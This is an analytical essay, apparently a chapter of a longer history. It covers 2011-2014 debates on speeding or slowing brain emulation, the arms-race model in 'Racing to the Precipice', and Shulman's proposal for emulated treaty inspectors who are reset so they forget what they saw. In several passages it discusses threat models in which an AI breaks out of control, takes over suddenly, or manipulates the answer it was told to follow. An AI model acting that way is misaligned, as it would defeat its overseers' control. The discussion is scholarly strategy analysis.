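As of December 2026, nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's. AI systems trained on text, code and other data write software, prove new theorems and do many other kinds of expert work. People still argue about whether any of them meets the 2011 definition of a human-level machine. But unless AI development stops for decades, the first machine to meet it will not be an emulation.

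Current plans for modelling the human brain are a long way from changing this. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), researchers at Stanford plan to collect data over five years and train a model on it to build a digital twin of the human brain, but it remains uncertain whether this is feasible or useful. Even if the model works, it may be a simulation in the Roadmap's sense rather than an emulation.

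The eight people who chose emulation in 2011 were almost certainly wrong. It is harder to say which of the other two groups was right, because language models are networks of artificial neurons, an idea that came from biology, but they resemble a brain only loosely.

The aeroplane argument was therefore right about which would come first, but only half right about why. Engineers did find it easier to build intelligence without copying a brain. However, they didn't first develop a theory of intelligence, as the argument assumed they would. They trained very large networks on enormous amounts of data, and still can't fully explain how the results work. A machine that neither copies the brain nor follows a theory of intelligence doesn't clearly fit The Uncertain Future's definitions. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey, who could choose contributing factors separately, came closer to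 what happened. About 40 per cent chose artificial neural networks, 37 per cent faster hardware and 36 per cent large datasets, though cognitive science was the most common choice, at 48 per cent.

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that somebody would build AI before anyone could emulate a brain. His argument holds up best, although AI builders needed very little of the neuroscience he expected to help them.

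The usual bottleneck in Sandberg's model now looks wrong as well. Schons ranks the shortage of biological data as the main obstacle, which fits the runs in which neuroscience came last. The model also left out the cost of scanning. By Schons's extrapolation, the first human wiring map alone would cost a hundred times the largest computing budget that Sandberg considered.

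## Speed up or slow down? The 2011 workshop and the dispute that followed

A few months after Salamon recommended that somebody investigate whether to accelerate emulation, her own institute took up the question at a two-day workshop following the October 2011 Singularity Summit. Most of the Singularity Institute and a few guests spent more than ten hours on it. They tentatively concluded that humanity should not accelerate the technologies that lead to emulation. Salamon and Muehlhauser published the outcome in 2012 as the *Singularity Summit 2011 Workshop Report*.

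This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2009 poll that Salamon cited, in which the vast majority believed that emulation would allow a safer route to AGI, because the two groups answered different questions. Someone can believe that emulation would be safer than other kinds of AI and still oppose paying for emulation research, because the research might produce something else first.

### What the participants estimated

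Salamon and Muehlhauser described the exercise as an expert elicitation, in which participants supplied judgements, some of them as probabilities, and the organisers combined these into a collective best guess. The group gave a roughly 14 per cent chance of a "win", meaning a good outcome for humanity, if de novo AI came first. That figure covers all de novo AI, whether or not its builders were aiming at Friendly AI. The group also thought neuromorphic AI was likely to arrive before emulation.

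The 14 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a win. Wei Dai, who considered himself and Nesov much more pessimistic than that, wondered whether the participants had included partial successes, such as an AI that fills the universe with matter arranged to do nothing but feel pleasure. A person who counts that as a win can give a higher number than Dai without being more hopeful about what will happen.

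The figure also combines careful and careless teams. If a careless team has practically no chance of a good result, 14 per cent could mean that a careful team has a 28 per cent chance of finishing first and succeeds half the time. It could equally mean that a careful team has only a 14 per cent chance of finishing first but always succeeds. More theory would help a good deal in the first case, but in the second the odds would improve only if a careful team became more likely to finish first.

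Salamon and Muehlhauser admitted "many shortcomings" in the design of the elicitation. One early reader added that none of the people involved seemed to be an academic neuroscientist. This is a serious gap because the group's answer depended partly on what a half-finished brain model could be used for. Outsiders also had little chance of checking the reasoning. Muehlhauser said in 2012 that people at the two institutes had spent thousands of hours discussing strategy but had published almost none of it. The estimates are best treated as the considered opinion of one organisation.

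### How emulation research might produce a different AI

Researchers need working models of a brain's parts long before they can emulate the whole brain. Suppose a team sets out to emulate Hanson's contract lawyer. It models single neurons and synapses, checks the models against recordings, and joins them into small circuits. Perhaps it gets a simulated patch of visual cortex to recognise objects. Nothing in the patch is specific to the lawyer, but an AI company could take the patch's learning rule, run it in a much larger network and train that network on whatever the company liked.

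The company's job is easier than the emulation team's because it needs only the parts of the brain that do useful work, and those parts don't have to work exactly as they do in one woman's head. The company can therefore finish while the team still has to scan a whole brain and reproduce her personality accurately.

The people who worried about this thought that neuromorphic AI would be worse than either an emulation or a more mathematical AI. Unlike an emulation, it would not copy a particular person, so nobody could trust it on the basis of knowing that person's character. Its makers would also have borrowed mechanisms they only partly understood, so they would probably find it harder to prove anything about its goals than the designers of a more mathematical AI would. Later writers kept this three-way comparison, including Eth (2017) in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial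 General Intelligence*.

Not everyone who read the workshop's conclusions accepted the forecast behind this. One reader thought a model neuron was only a building block, like a transistor, and that building a mind from model neurons might be about as hard as building one from transistors. The reply was that evolution had already optimised neurons for intelligence, which nobody has done for transistors, and that engineers can take inspiration from a finished brain. Some of the brain's subsystems are also simpler than others, so people will very likely be able to simulate those before the whole brain.

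The reply is a good one for useful partial results, which will almost certainly come before a complete emulation. It is much less clear whether a generally intelligent machine will too. Fukushima's neocognitron borrowed the layout of the visual cortex in 1980, and it led to better image recognition rather than general intelligence. A partial model would be dangerous in the way the workshop's participants feared only if it included whatever lets a brain plan and reason about nearly anything, and that may be among the last things researchers work out.

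Another critic argued that simulating cells would lead to a very gradual change, because the first rough models of a brain would run slower than real time and cost far more to run than a person does to support. Early work would also run on weaker computers, making a sudden jump even less likely. This is close to Hanson's old argument about hardware overhang. It is a fair answer to anyone who expects a brain model to become superintelligent overnight, but the worry about neuromorphic AI doesn't depend on a sudden jump. The critic's opponent pointed out that people could also be harmed by a weapon that grows steadily more powerful if they never learn to aim it.

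The same critic also argued that neuroscience might help with safety. An AI that is supposed to avoid causing suffering has to recognise it, perhaps in a mind quite unlike a human one, and it is hard to see how anyone could specify that without knowing what suffering consists of in a brain. If so, some of the knowledge that spills over from emulation research would improve the odds of de novo AI being safe, though nobody estimated how much.

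The question was never settled. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the announcement of a later meeting that Sandberg co-hosted, mentions the earlier concern that this neuroscience might advance AGI without helping safety, and says no consensus developed. The leading AI systems of 2026 owe little to detailed brain mapping, so the spillover has been small so far. That is only weak evidence against the argument, because researchers still don't have the accurate circuit models that were expected to advance AGI.

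### Why arriving sooner seemed worse

The group treated timing, rather than spillover alone, as the tiebreaker. Money and effort spent on emulation would, "if anything, cause machine superintelligence to be created sooner", and other things being equal, an earlier date seemed to make a good outcome less likely. The word "tiebreaker" suggests that the arguments on the two sides were fairly close before the group considered timing.

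Extra years are valuable if people use them to prepare. In 2011 very few people worked on how to make a powerful AI safe, so there was a lot of room for improvement. But Nesov, in an argument with Wei Dai about which research to do, pointed out that a catastrophe can come sooner without becoming more probable, as when it is certain to happen anyway. He added that disaster can still follow a period without one, whereas a working Friendly AI would be permanent. He concluded that it can make sense to accept a nearer danger in exchange for a somewhat better chance of Friendly AI.

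He was defending work on the theory of Friendly AI, not brain scanning, but the point holds for both. The harm done by an earlier date depends on how much safer the world would have become in the lost years. That harm is small if hardly anybody works on safety, or if safety work can't get far until the machines exist.

### The choice as an inequality

The workshop's considerations can be written as a short formula. Let *w* be the chance of a good outcome, written *w*_em if emulation comes first, *w*_dn if de novo AI does and *w*_nm if neuromorphic AI does. *w*_em covers everything that follows emulation, including the AI that emulations later build. It equals *q* × *r* from the earlier discussion of Salamon's talk, where *q* is the chance of getting through the emulation stage and *r* is the chance that the AI built afterwards turns out well.

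Now suppose that somebody pays for a push on emulation research. The push moves a probability *E* from "de novo AI comes first" to "emulation comes first", and a probability *N* from "de novo AI comes first" to "neuromorphic AI comes first". It also brings some arrival dates forward, which lowers the overall chance of a good outcome by *c*. The total change is

*E* × (*w*_em − *w*_dn) + *N* × (*w*_nm − *w*_dn) − *c*

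so the push helps only when

*E* × (*w*_em − *w*_dn) > *N* × (*w*_dn − *w*_nm) + *c*

The left side is the benefit of getting emulations instead of de novo AI. The right side contains the harm from getting neuromorphic AI by mistake and the harm from getting everything sooner.

Only the 14 per cent for *w*_dn comes from the workshop. The other numbers in this example are made up to show how the formula behaves. Suppose *w*_em is 24 per cent, which is what *q* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.3 would give, and *w*_nm is 8 per cent. If the push moves two percentage points to each of the brain-based routes, the benefit is 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.20 percentage points, and the harm from spillover is 0.02 × 0.06, or 0.12 points. The push therefore helps slightly if the cost of earlier arrival is left out.

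*E* and *N* concern only the few futures in which the push changes what comes first, but *c*, the loss from having less time to prepare, also applies in futures where a brain-based machine would have come first anyway and now comes earlier. Suppose that one of the brain-based routes comes first in half of all futures, that the push brings it forward by two years, and that each year of preparation adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome. Then *c* is 0.5 × 2 × 0.1, or 0.10 percentage points, which is enough to turn the small benefit into a small harm.

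| Illustrative case (*w*_dn = 14% throughout) | *E* | *N* | *w*_em | *w*_nm | *c* (points) | Change in chance of a good outcome (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shifts, timing ignored | 2% | 2% | 24% | 8% | 0 | +0.08 |
| Equal shifts, timing counted | 2% | 2% | 24% | 8% | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Twice as much spillover | 2% | 4% | 24% | 8% | 0.10 | −0.14 |
| Twice as much spillover, but neuromorphic AI is no worse than de novo AI | 2% | 4% | 24% | 14% | 0.10 | +0.10 |
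| Twice as much spillover, but emulation is far safer | 2% | 4% | 50% | 8% | 0.10 | +0.38 |

Modest changes to the numbers reverse the sign of the result, and nobody knew those numbers to within a factor of two, so it isn't surprising that sensible people disagreed. The group was probably right to call its conclusion a best guess "given the considerations evaluated so far".

The forecast about neuromorphic AI has a more definite use. Of the probability that a push takes away from de novo AI, let *x* be the share that goes to neuromorphic AI, with the rest going to emulation. Ignoring the timing cost, the push helps only if

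(1 − *x*) × (*w*_em − *w*_dn) > *x* × (*w*_dn − *w*_nm)

With the first set of numbers, *x* has to be below 62.5 per cent. If emulation gives a 50 per cent chance of a good outcome, *x* can be as high as about 86 per cent. The participants thought neuromorphic AI was likely to arrive before emulation, but "likely" could easily mean a probability above or below those thresholds.

The value of *x* must also vary between projects. Readers who discussed the workshop's conclusion were interested in one large project that planned to simulate a human brain. On its website, the project promised better diagnosis and treatment of brain disease, low-energy technologies "with brain-like intelligence" and a new generation of robots. The website described no plan to scan an individual, and the listed benefits didn't require such a scan. A project like that could advance neuromorphic AI a lot while bringing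 a faithful copy of anybody only slightly closer. Its *x* might be close to one, in which case even a very optimistic view of emulation would not justify funding it on safety grounds.

The formula assumes that the push doesn't change the *w* values, although neuroscience might teach people something about safety, and an emulation built in a hurry might be worse than one built slowly. It also covers only a push to speed emulation up. The group advised against accelerating emulation, which is a weaker recommendation than slowing it down. Anyone who tried to slow it would have to persuade neuroscientists and their funders to give up medical research, and if the attempt failed, the safety researchers might lose whatever goodwill they had.

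### What to speed up instead

Wei Dai noticed that the argument from timing went further than the group had intended, because if a sooner date is bad, humanity shouldn't accelerate de novo AI either. Muehlhauser agreed, and said that he and Salamon had explicitly recommended this in their recent paper, as Yudkowsky had in his 2008 chapter.

*Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) recommends "differential intellectual progress", which means giving intellectual work that reduces risk priority over work that increases it. The idea extends Bostrom's differential technological development from technologies to ideas. For AI, Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted progress on safety, including its philosophical problems, to outpace progress on capability, so that people would know how to build a safe superhuman AI before they knew how to build just any superhuman AI.

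Wei Dai thought that the workshop and the paper together pointed to three possible policies:

- favour the parts of emulation research that contribute least to neuromorphic AI
- favour Friendly AI over de novo AI in general
- make biological humans more intelligent, so that better minds could work on the problem

The first policy shows that the workshop's conclusion was narrower than it sounds. Advancing emulation in general may not satisfy the inequality even if advancing one well-chosen part of it does, because *x* is lower for that part. Dai admitted that he knew much less about emulation than about decision theory, but he guessed that emulation offered more research of this kind than Friendly AI did. He gave no examples, but a plausible one is better preservation of whole brains, which is necessary for copying a particular person but of little use to an AI company.

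Dai saw more difficulty in the second policy because he worried about helping unsafe projects, the same worry that had led him to put decision theory aside. The only safe topics he could think of were ethics and the philosophy of how to do philosophy, which he called "not really things you can throw resources at". Nesov doubted that a few theorists would slow anyone down by stopping. Dai answered that their circle included a large portion of all the people trying to get decision theory right for AI, so their choices might matter more than Nesov supposed. Nesov also suggested working without talking openly about their results, but Dai thought secrets were very hard to keep.

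By 2026 this part of the debate looks dated, because companies built the strongest AI systems without first perfecting decision theory. The general recommendation has held up better than the particular worry because it doesn't depend on which kind of AI is easiest to build. It requires only that people can tell safety research from capability research in advance, though Dai's trouble doing so in his own field suggests that this is often hard.

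### Hanson's case for hurrying

Hanson reached nearly the opposite conclusion two months after the workshop. In *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* (Hanson, 2011) he listed seven considerations, later adding two from his readers' comments, and explained how much weight he gave to most of them. ("Em" is his short word for an emulation.)

Hanson began with the lives of the emulations. Some people regard a population of workers on subsistence wages as an abomination and would like to delay or prevent it. Others reason that a vast number of emulations with lives worth living would add up to a great good. Hanson was confident that the emulations would be numerous and their lives worth living.

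One commenter objected that the calculation stops too early. By Hanson's own estimates of growth, an era of humanlike emulations might last only a few years and happen almost entirely in the solar system, whereas the future could last trillions of years and spread much further. Someone who wants to maximise total well-being should therefore care almost entirely about how the emulation era affects what comes afterwards. This is a strong objection for people who add up well-being in that way. Five years is a trillionth of five trillion years, so at an equal population and quality of life per year, even a one-in-a-trillion change in the chance of reaching that long future would matter as much as the whole era. The objection is weaker for people who give special weight to those who will be alive soon.

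Delay might also improve public debate by giving people more time to think seriously about emulation. But they might not start until they saw somebody trying to build one, in which case an earlier start would lead to a better discussion overall. Others believed that early publicity makes such transitions go worse, and cited nanotechnology. Hanson guessed, without much confidence, that neither delay nor early publicity would do much good.

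He gave more weight to wealth. A richer and more capable civilisation is less likely to be wiped out by most disasters, and emulations would make the world rich faster. They would also survive a biological disaster especially well, since viruses that infect people can't infect software, though he did not mention that computer viruses might. He gave the most weight to disruption from the transition, and thought it depended on which of the necessary technologies matured last. This was a reason to hurry brain scanning and cell modelling relative to computing.

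Hanson took the Singularity Institute's concerns into account. People who fear that a single self-improving AI will suddenly take over the world, and who want to prove in advance that they can control it, have reason to delay most AI technology, including emulation. But if such a proof is impossible, people will have to control the AI as it runs. That is easier if the controllers are fast and numerous, as emulations could be, which is a reason to hurry emulation. Hanson gave both points less weight than the others because he thought a sudden takeover by one machine was pretty unlikely.

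He supported that judgement with the "Great Filter", his name for whatever prevents dead matter from turning into civilisations that spread visibly across space. Astronomers see no such civilisations, so something must stop nearly all of them from appearing, and it may still lie ahead of humanity. That should make people worry more about disasters that would leave the universe empty. An AI that destroyed its makers could still spread visibly through space, so the absence of visible civilisations raises the estimated risk from, say, an engineered plague much more than the risk from AI. This is a reasonable argument about which dangers to worry about most, but it doesn't show that the danger from AI is small.

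The two considerations he added from the comments also conflict. Competition might make future people very unlike present ones, and some readers hoped the world would organise to prevent this. Until it did, they would want as little change as possible, and emulations would bring change quickly. On the other hand, emulations who aren't poor need never die, so each year of delay means more deaths, at least if a copy counts as the survival of the person scanned. If uploading kills that person, delay may be better. In any case, the first emulations would be much too expensive to save more than a handful of people.

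On balance, Hanson wanted to speed up cell modelling most and scanning somewhat less, and weakly favoured delaying computing. He disagreed with the workshop about nearly every quantity in the inequality except neuromorphic spillover, which the participants had argued about most and which he did not discuss in the post. He thought an AI takeover was improbable, so changing the order of arrival would do little to prevent one. He also thought that earlier growth made civilisation safer, which makes *c* a benefit instead of a harm.

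That omission matters because the technology he most wanted to speed up is the one most likely to cause the outcome he left out. An AI company would have much more use for a good general model of how brain cells compute and learn than for the wiring of one particular lawyer's brain. Hanson could reasonably ignore this as long as he expected AI by other methods to be very far off and any takeover to be unlikely. For anyone who thinks a takeover has a substantial probability, his advice is the riskiest version of the policy that the workshop rejected.

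### Divided opinion at Oxford

After the workshop, someone following the dispute wrote to Stuart Armstrong to ask for the Future of Humanity Institute's position. Armstrong replied that it was "by no means uniform". His colleagues disagreed about whether emulation research would lead to neuromorphic AI, whether emulation would make Friendly AI more likely, and whether the world was more likely to survive if emulation came before AI than if it came after. They also disagreed about the effects of emulation itself, which might range from Hanson's economy of impoverished copies to an end to death.

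These are largely disagreements about *N* and *w*_em. Armstrong himself thought *w*_em was high, because a successful emulation would make Friendly AI "tremendously easier". One familiar reason was that emulations could keep pace with a fast AI and make it harder for the AI to break out. A more original reason, similar to a suggestion by the researcher Paul Christiano, was that the builders of an AI could tell it to do whatever a particular emulation would advise after running for a thousand subjective years.

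With an instruction like that, the builders don't have to write down what humans value. They can point to a program that already contains a person's values and has time to work out their consequences. If the program is the contract lawyer, the AI has to find out what she would say after a thousand years of thought and then do it.

The proposal is an ingenious way to avoid what Yudkowsky called philosophical failure, the choice of a wrong goal, but it does less about technical failure. The builders still need an AI that tries to follow the instruction, and a badly built one might try to influence the answer instead. Human minds evolved to last less than a hundred years, and nobody knows whether the lawyer would become wise or go mad over a thousand. The builders could shorten the period, consult many different people or ask the emulations to check one another, but they would be testing these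 measures on a problem where a mistake might be permanent.

Armstrong also reported that the more neurobiology people at his institute knew, the harder they generally thought it would be to get neuromorphic AI out of a partial emulation. This was the workshop's main worry, and since the workshop seems not to have included any academic neuroscientists, it may have overestimated the danger.

This deserves some weight, but less than it first seems to. Armstrong was giving his impression of a small group of colleagues and did not poll them. People who know how complicated the brain is may also be bad at judging how much of that complexity an engineer can leave out. And the formula depends mainly on how *N* compares with *E*. Somebody who has spent years studying synapses may well think that both neuromorphic AI and emulation are harder than computer scientists suppose, which could leave *x* about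 the same.

In his email, Armstrong estimated that the conflicting opinions at Oxford added up to a "weak consensus" towards emulation. His correspondent compared this with the weak consensus against it at the Singularity Institute's workshop and concluded that there was no strong case for trying to shift the probabilities in either direction.

That was a sensible conclusion for practical purposes, though the two groups had not reached their views independently. Shulman spent weeks at a time in Oxford, and by Muehlhauser's account people from the two institutes had been discussing strategy with each other for years. After so much discussion, their remaining disagreement probably reflects different hunches about numbers that none of them could measure. Their positions were also closer in practice than the two phrases suggest, since a group that opposes accelerating emulation and a group that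 mildly favours it can both accept leaving the field alone.

On 19 May 2014 the same correspondent added a note after speaking to Andrew Snyder-Beattie, the academic project manager at the Oxford institute. Snyder-Beattie said there was a consensus at the institute in favour of slowing progress on all artificial intelligence, and that people there thought emulations could be less safe than AI constructed mathematically.

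The note is a second-hand summary of one conversation, and it doesn't record how many people held each view or how strongly. If it is accurate, opinion at Oxford had moved a long way from Armstrong's weak consensus in favour of emulation. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because a person can want all AI to come later and still prefer emulation to come first, and "could be less safe" is only a claim about what is possible. But someone who mainly wants more time has little reason to fund a technology that would leave less of it, and that consideration had broken the tie at the 2011 workshop.

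## Arms races and treaties: the early proposals for coordination

A project that slows down gives the world little extra time to prepare if its rivals keep going. Anyone at the two institutes who wanted more time therefore needed a way to make competitors slow down too. Shulman worked on this problem between 2009 and 2013, partly with Armstrong and Bostrom, and one of his proposals was to use emulations as treaty inspectors.

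### Why they expected a race

In his 2008 post *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman described when a leading emulation project would pull ahead of the others. Once running an emulated engineer cost less than hiring a human one, the project would no longer need outside staff or agreements with competitors. It could use every computer it acquired to run more engineers.

A private firm might try to do this in secret. Its emulations could produce music, games and books, and sell them online through an existing company without telling buyers who made them. The firm could also ask a few dozen billionaires and chief executives for time on their server farms, and prove its capabilities by writing a complex text on any subject immediately after a request. But Shulman expected governments to seize any project they noticed, so the serious competitors would be states.

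In an extended abstract about AI, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that those states would be competing for a lead that might let one of them disarm its rivals safely. They didn't expect drones and other automated weapons to upset the balance between great powers, because a country that lags slightly in drones can still deter an attack with nuclear missiles. An intelligence explosion would be different because it would speed up all later invention, so a rival only months behind might be many generations of technology behind.

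They looked at nuclear history to estimate the likely size of a lead. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project and Britain had taken part in it. Salamon's talk that summer used the gap between the first two tests as its example. Leads in software may be shorter than these, because a stolen program needs only computers to run it, whereas a country that steals a bomb design still has to produce the uranium or plutonium.

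### How AI differs from the bomb

Several authors had called for regulation to slow the arrival of intelligent machines. Others replied that countries would compete to escape the rules, and some of them cited failed attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, asked how intelligent software, including both designed AI and emulations, differs from nuclear weapons. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists it as a conference paper of about 1,800 words. MIRI's publication list credits Armstrong as co-author.

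The 2011 abstract develops the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. One difference is the danger of an accident during development. Before the first nuclear test, scientists calculated informally whether it might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and found this extremely improbable, though they made a more formal analysis only after the tests. Nuclear history therefore contains little evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a serious risk of destroying the world.

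Shulman and Armstrong thought leaders might really face that choice with AI, because everyone would suffer from a disaster but the winner would get most of the benefits of being first. The countries most likely to take the lead would also be the most optimistic about the risk, or the least concerned about it.

States would therefore have more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and countries can tolerate one more nuclear power. But an AI treaty would be harder to verify. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, whereas AI research requires only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout every country that signed.

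Emulation is easier to detect at first, because a government would struggle to hide the huge scanning operation that the 2008 Roadmap described. It becomes harder to detect once somebody has a good scan, because the scan is a computer file and easy to hide.

Enforcement is also harder. Other countries can punish a nuclear violation after they discover it, but a country that secretly completes an intelligence explosion may be too strong to punish. Suppose that a cheat gains *G* if it finishes undetected and loses *L* if inspectors catch it in time, which happens with probability *d*. The treaty deters cheating only if

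*d* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

Inspectors need to catch more than half of all cheats if the gain from cheating equals the loss from being caught, and 91 per cent if the gain is ten times the loss.

Some people think it is a mistake to compare AI to weapons. NIPP (2026), an American think tank on defence policy, criticises the American and Chinese governments for treating AI as a class of weapons that a treaty can count and cap, when it is a general-purpose capability. It adds that China is behind in several critical areas and would gain if everyone else slowed down. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, also judges traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI.

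Shulman and Armstrong had largely anticipated the point about general-purpose technology. They expected the economic and medical benefits of AI to make restrictions very unpopular, and thought an outright ban would need strong evidence of high near-term risk. They were more hopeful about agreements to develop AI carefully and share the benefits. Inspectors would not have to count AIs under such an agreement, but they would have to see what people are doing with their computers, which is much more intrusive than counting missiles.

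### Inspectors who forget what they have seen

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) discusses work by Coe and Vaynman on why arms control is so rare. Ideally, an inspection would reveal only whether a country is keeping the treaty. If an intrusive inspection would also reveal secrets that an enemy could use, the country may prefer an arms race.

In his 2010 paper on superorganisms, Shulman suggested how two countries that distrust each other could restrict a dangerous technology. If each staffed its government with copies of one thoroughly tested person, they could form joint inspection teams that include copies from both sides. Neither country would have to trust the other's inspectors, because its own would be on the same team.

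The team of inspectors runs inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering. Both countries can read the program's code, and all the inspectors can examine the input from its cameras and other sensors. Each inspector also has an independent way to alert the outside world, so the rest of the team can't hide a violation by outvoting or silencing her.

Inspectors may send only short, public messages. Length matters because a longer message can leak more information. Dividing a country of ten million square kilometres into squares 100 metres wide gives a billion squares, so identifying one takes about 30 bits. A message of 100 random-looking letters carries about 470 bits, enough to reveal the positions of 15 missile launchers. A message that can only mean "compliant" or "violation" carries one bit.

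An inspector who remembered which parts of a code she had already sent could leak all of it, even through one-bit messages. The program therefore returns the whole team to a saved state at regular intervals, so the inspectors forget everything they saw. A country could then let foreign inspectors go anywhere without fearing that what they learned would help an attacker, though Shulman made an exception for attacks that punish a violation.

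This is a clever answer to the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, but an inspector who remembers only today will see nothing wrong if a laboratory orders a few more computers than it needs every week. The team could keep records inside the sealed program, but the host would then have to worry about them. Reading the code also doesn't prove that a computer on foreign soil is running that code, or that its cameras show a real laboratory.

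More countries could join by adding their own copies to the teams and admitting the teams to their territory. Ten countries with a separate treaty between each pair would need 45 inspection systems, but one joint system could serve them all. Shulman thought that expanding this way could unite many superorganisms in a singleton.

He imagined teams of emulations that would observe and test every person in the world. This would be feasible only if each emulation needed very little computing power. A 2026 estimate put the requirement at 20,000 chips per emulation. At that rate, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 inspectors.

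The scheme also comes too late to restrain the race to build the first emulation, because both sides need reliable emulations before they can start inspecting. It could only govern what comes afterwards, such as risky experiments on emulations or their attempts to build AI. The 2011 abstract includes a similar idea for AI, in which a country whose early systems give it a decisive advantage uses them to enforce safety rules and "go slow" on later steps. Both ideas take effect only after the first race, so getting through that race would require other means.

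Of these proposals, only the joint teams were designed for emulations. Their resets would work for any software mind whose state can be saved, including an AI. But with an emulation, each country can start from a citizen it already knows. Two countries that used AI inspectors would each need some other reason to trust the AI.

### Trading caution for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used game theory to work out how cautious teams would be in a race to build the first AI. In their model, each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. If *μ* is large, differences in capability affect who wins much more than reductions in safety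 do.

In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The solution is the Nash equilibrium, the levels of safety at which no team would do better by changing its own.

Suppose two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1 know nothing about either team's capability, and both start at a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 and losing is worth nothing, so the team gains 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now slightly more dangerous, so it loses 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams have reason to keep cutting safety.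 They stop at 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

If enmity is 0.5 instead, a rival's success is worth half as much as one's own. Starting from complete safety, a cut of 0.01 gains 0.01 × 0.5 and costs exactly the same, so neither team has a reason to begin cutting. In general, when nobody knows any capabilities, each team chooses

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

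or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The paper's formulas for all three states of knowledge give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
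| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer in every case, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. But more teams can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five.

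Surprisingly, knowledge increases the danger. When everyone knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 1, a team at 0.9 whose rival is at 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.8. If the two are at 0.7 and 0.4, the leader chooses only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Teams without this knowledge would have chosen 0.5 in both cases. On average, the risk added in close races outweighs the risk removed in uneven ones.

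The percentages depend on simple assumptions and aren't forecasts. The model also assumes that every team knows exactly how risky its own project is. Shulman and Armstrong had worried about teams that underestimate the risk, and including such teams would make the race look more dangerous.

### Should rivals know how far each other has got?

Armstrong and colleagues recommended reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They also suggested that teams might sometimes do better to keep their knowledge private, but noted that secrecy makes trust and agreements harder to achieve. (Eckersley and Sandberg's case for open development rests on other grounds.)

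Suppose that two teams in the model start out ignorant, with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and a programme of mutual visits reveals everyone's capability. If the visits also reduce enmity to 0.5, the risk falls from 50 to 42 per cent. If enmity falls only to 0.8, the risk rises to 59 per cent. The visits reduce the risk only if they bring enmity below about 0.63. Teams that have already spied on each other start at a risk of 67 per cent, so any reduction in enmity lowers their risk.

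A treaty could avoid the problem by having inspectors check precautions without reporting progress. Shulman's forgetful inspectors would suit this role because a one-bit message can confirm that a laboratory is following the safety rules without revealing how close it is to finishing. If both sides could rely on such checks, they could agree on complete safety rather than stay at the Nash equilibrium.

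### From an AI race to an emulation race

Armstrong and colleagues designed the model for AI but thought it could apply to other technologies that give a large advantage to whoever develops them first. Emulation fits that description, but the model's trade-off between caution and speed suits it less well. In the model, every failure is a disaster for all the teams, while a hurried scan may produce a damaged person without endangering everybody else.

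Emulation may also depend more on money, machines and skill than on taking risks, which means a higher *μ*. With two teams, *μ* = 5 and *e* = 1, the model gives no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, about 5 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 19 per cent if both teams know both. The larger worry in an emulation race is what the winner would do with billions of loyal copies. The model includes that worry only as enmity (*e*), and it counts a flawless emulation as a success even if it lets one government rule the world.

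The original model applies more directly to the next race, in which teams of emulations compete to build AI. Like human teams, they would be tempted to cut corners unless one group was far enough ahead to take its time.

### When enforcement never ends

Shulman warned that copied officials could enforce permanent totalitarianism, which he counted as an existential risk in its own right. Shulman and Armstrong similarly warned that a country could use a monopoly on AI to entrench itself. Both papers cite Bryan Caplan's 2008 chapter on totalitarianism.

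The joint teams offer some protection, because no single government controls them. But their independent alarms protect the member governments from one another. If all the governments agreed to treat political opposition as a treaty violation, none of their inspectors would have a reason to object, and no foreign power would be left to shelter the opponents. Regular resets would also keep the inspectors from coming to doubt their work.

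If inspectors could send only one bit about one dangerous technology, they would be of little use for hunting dissidents, so the danger would depend on who could change the program. The founders could require every member's consent to any change. That would make it hard to turn the inspectors against ordinary citizens, but just as hard to correct the treaty if it banned something harmless or missed something dangerous.

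## Eckersley and Sandberg on the order of research and the size of the shock

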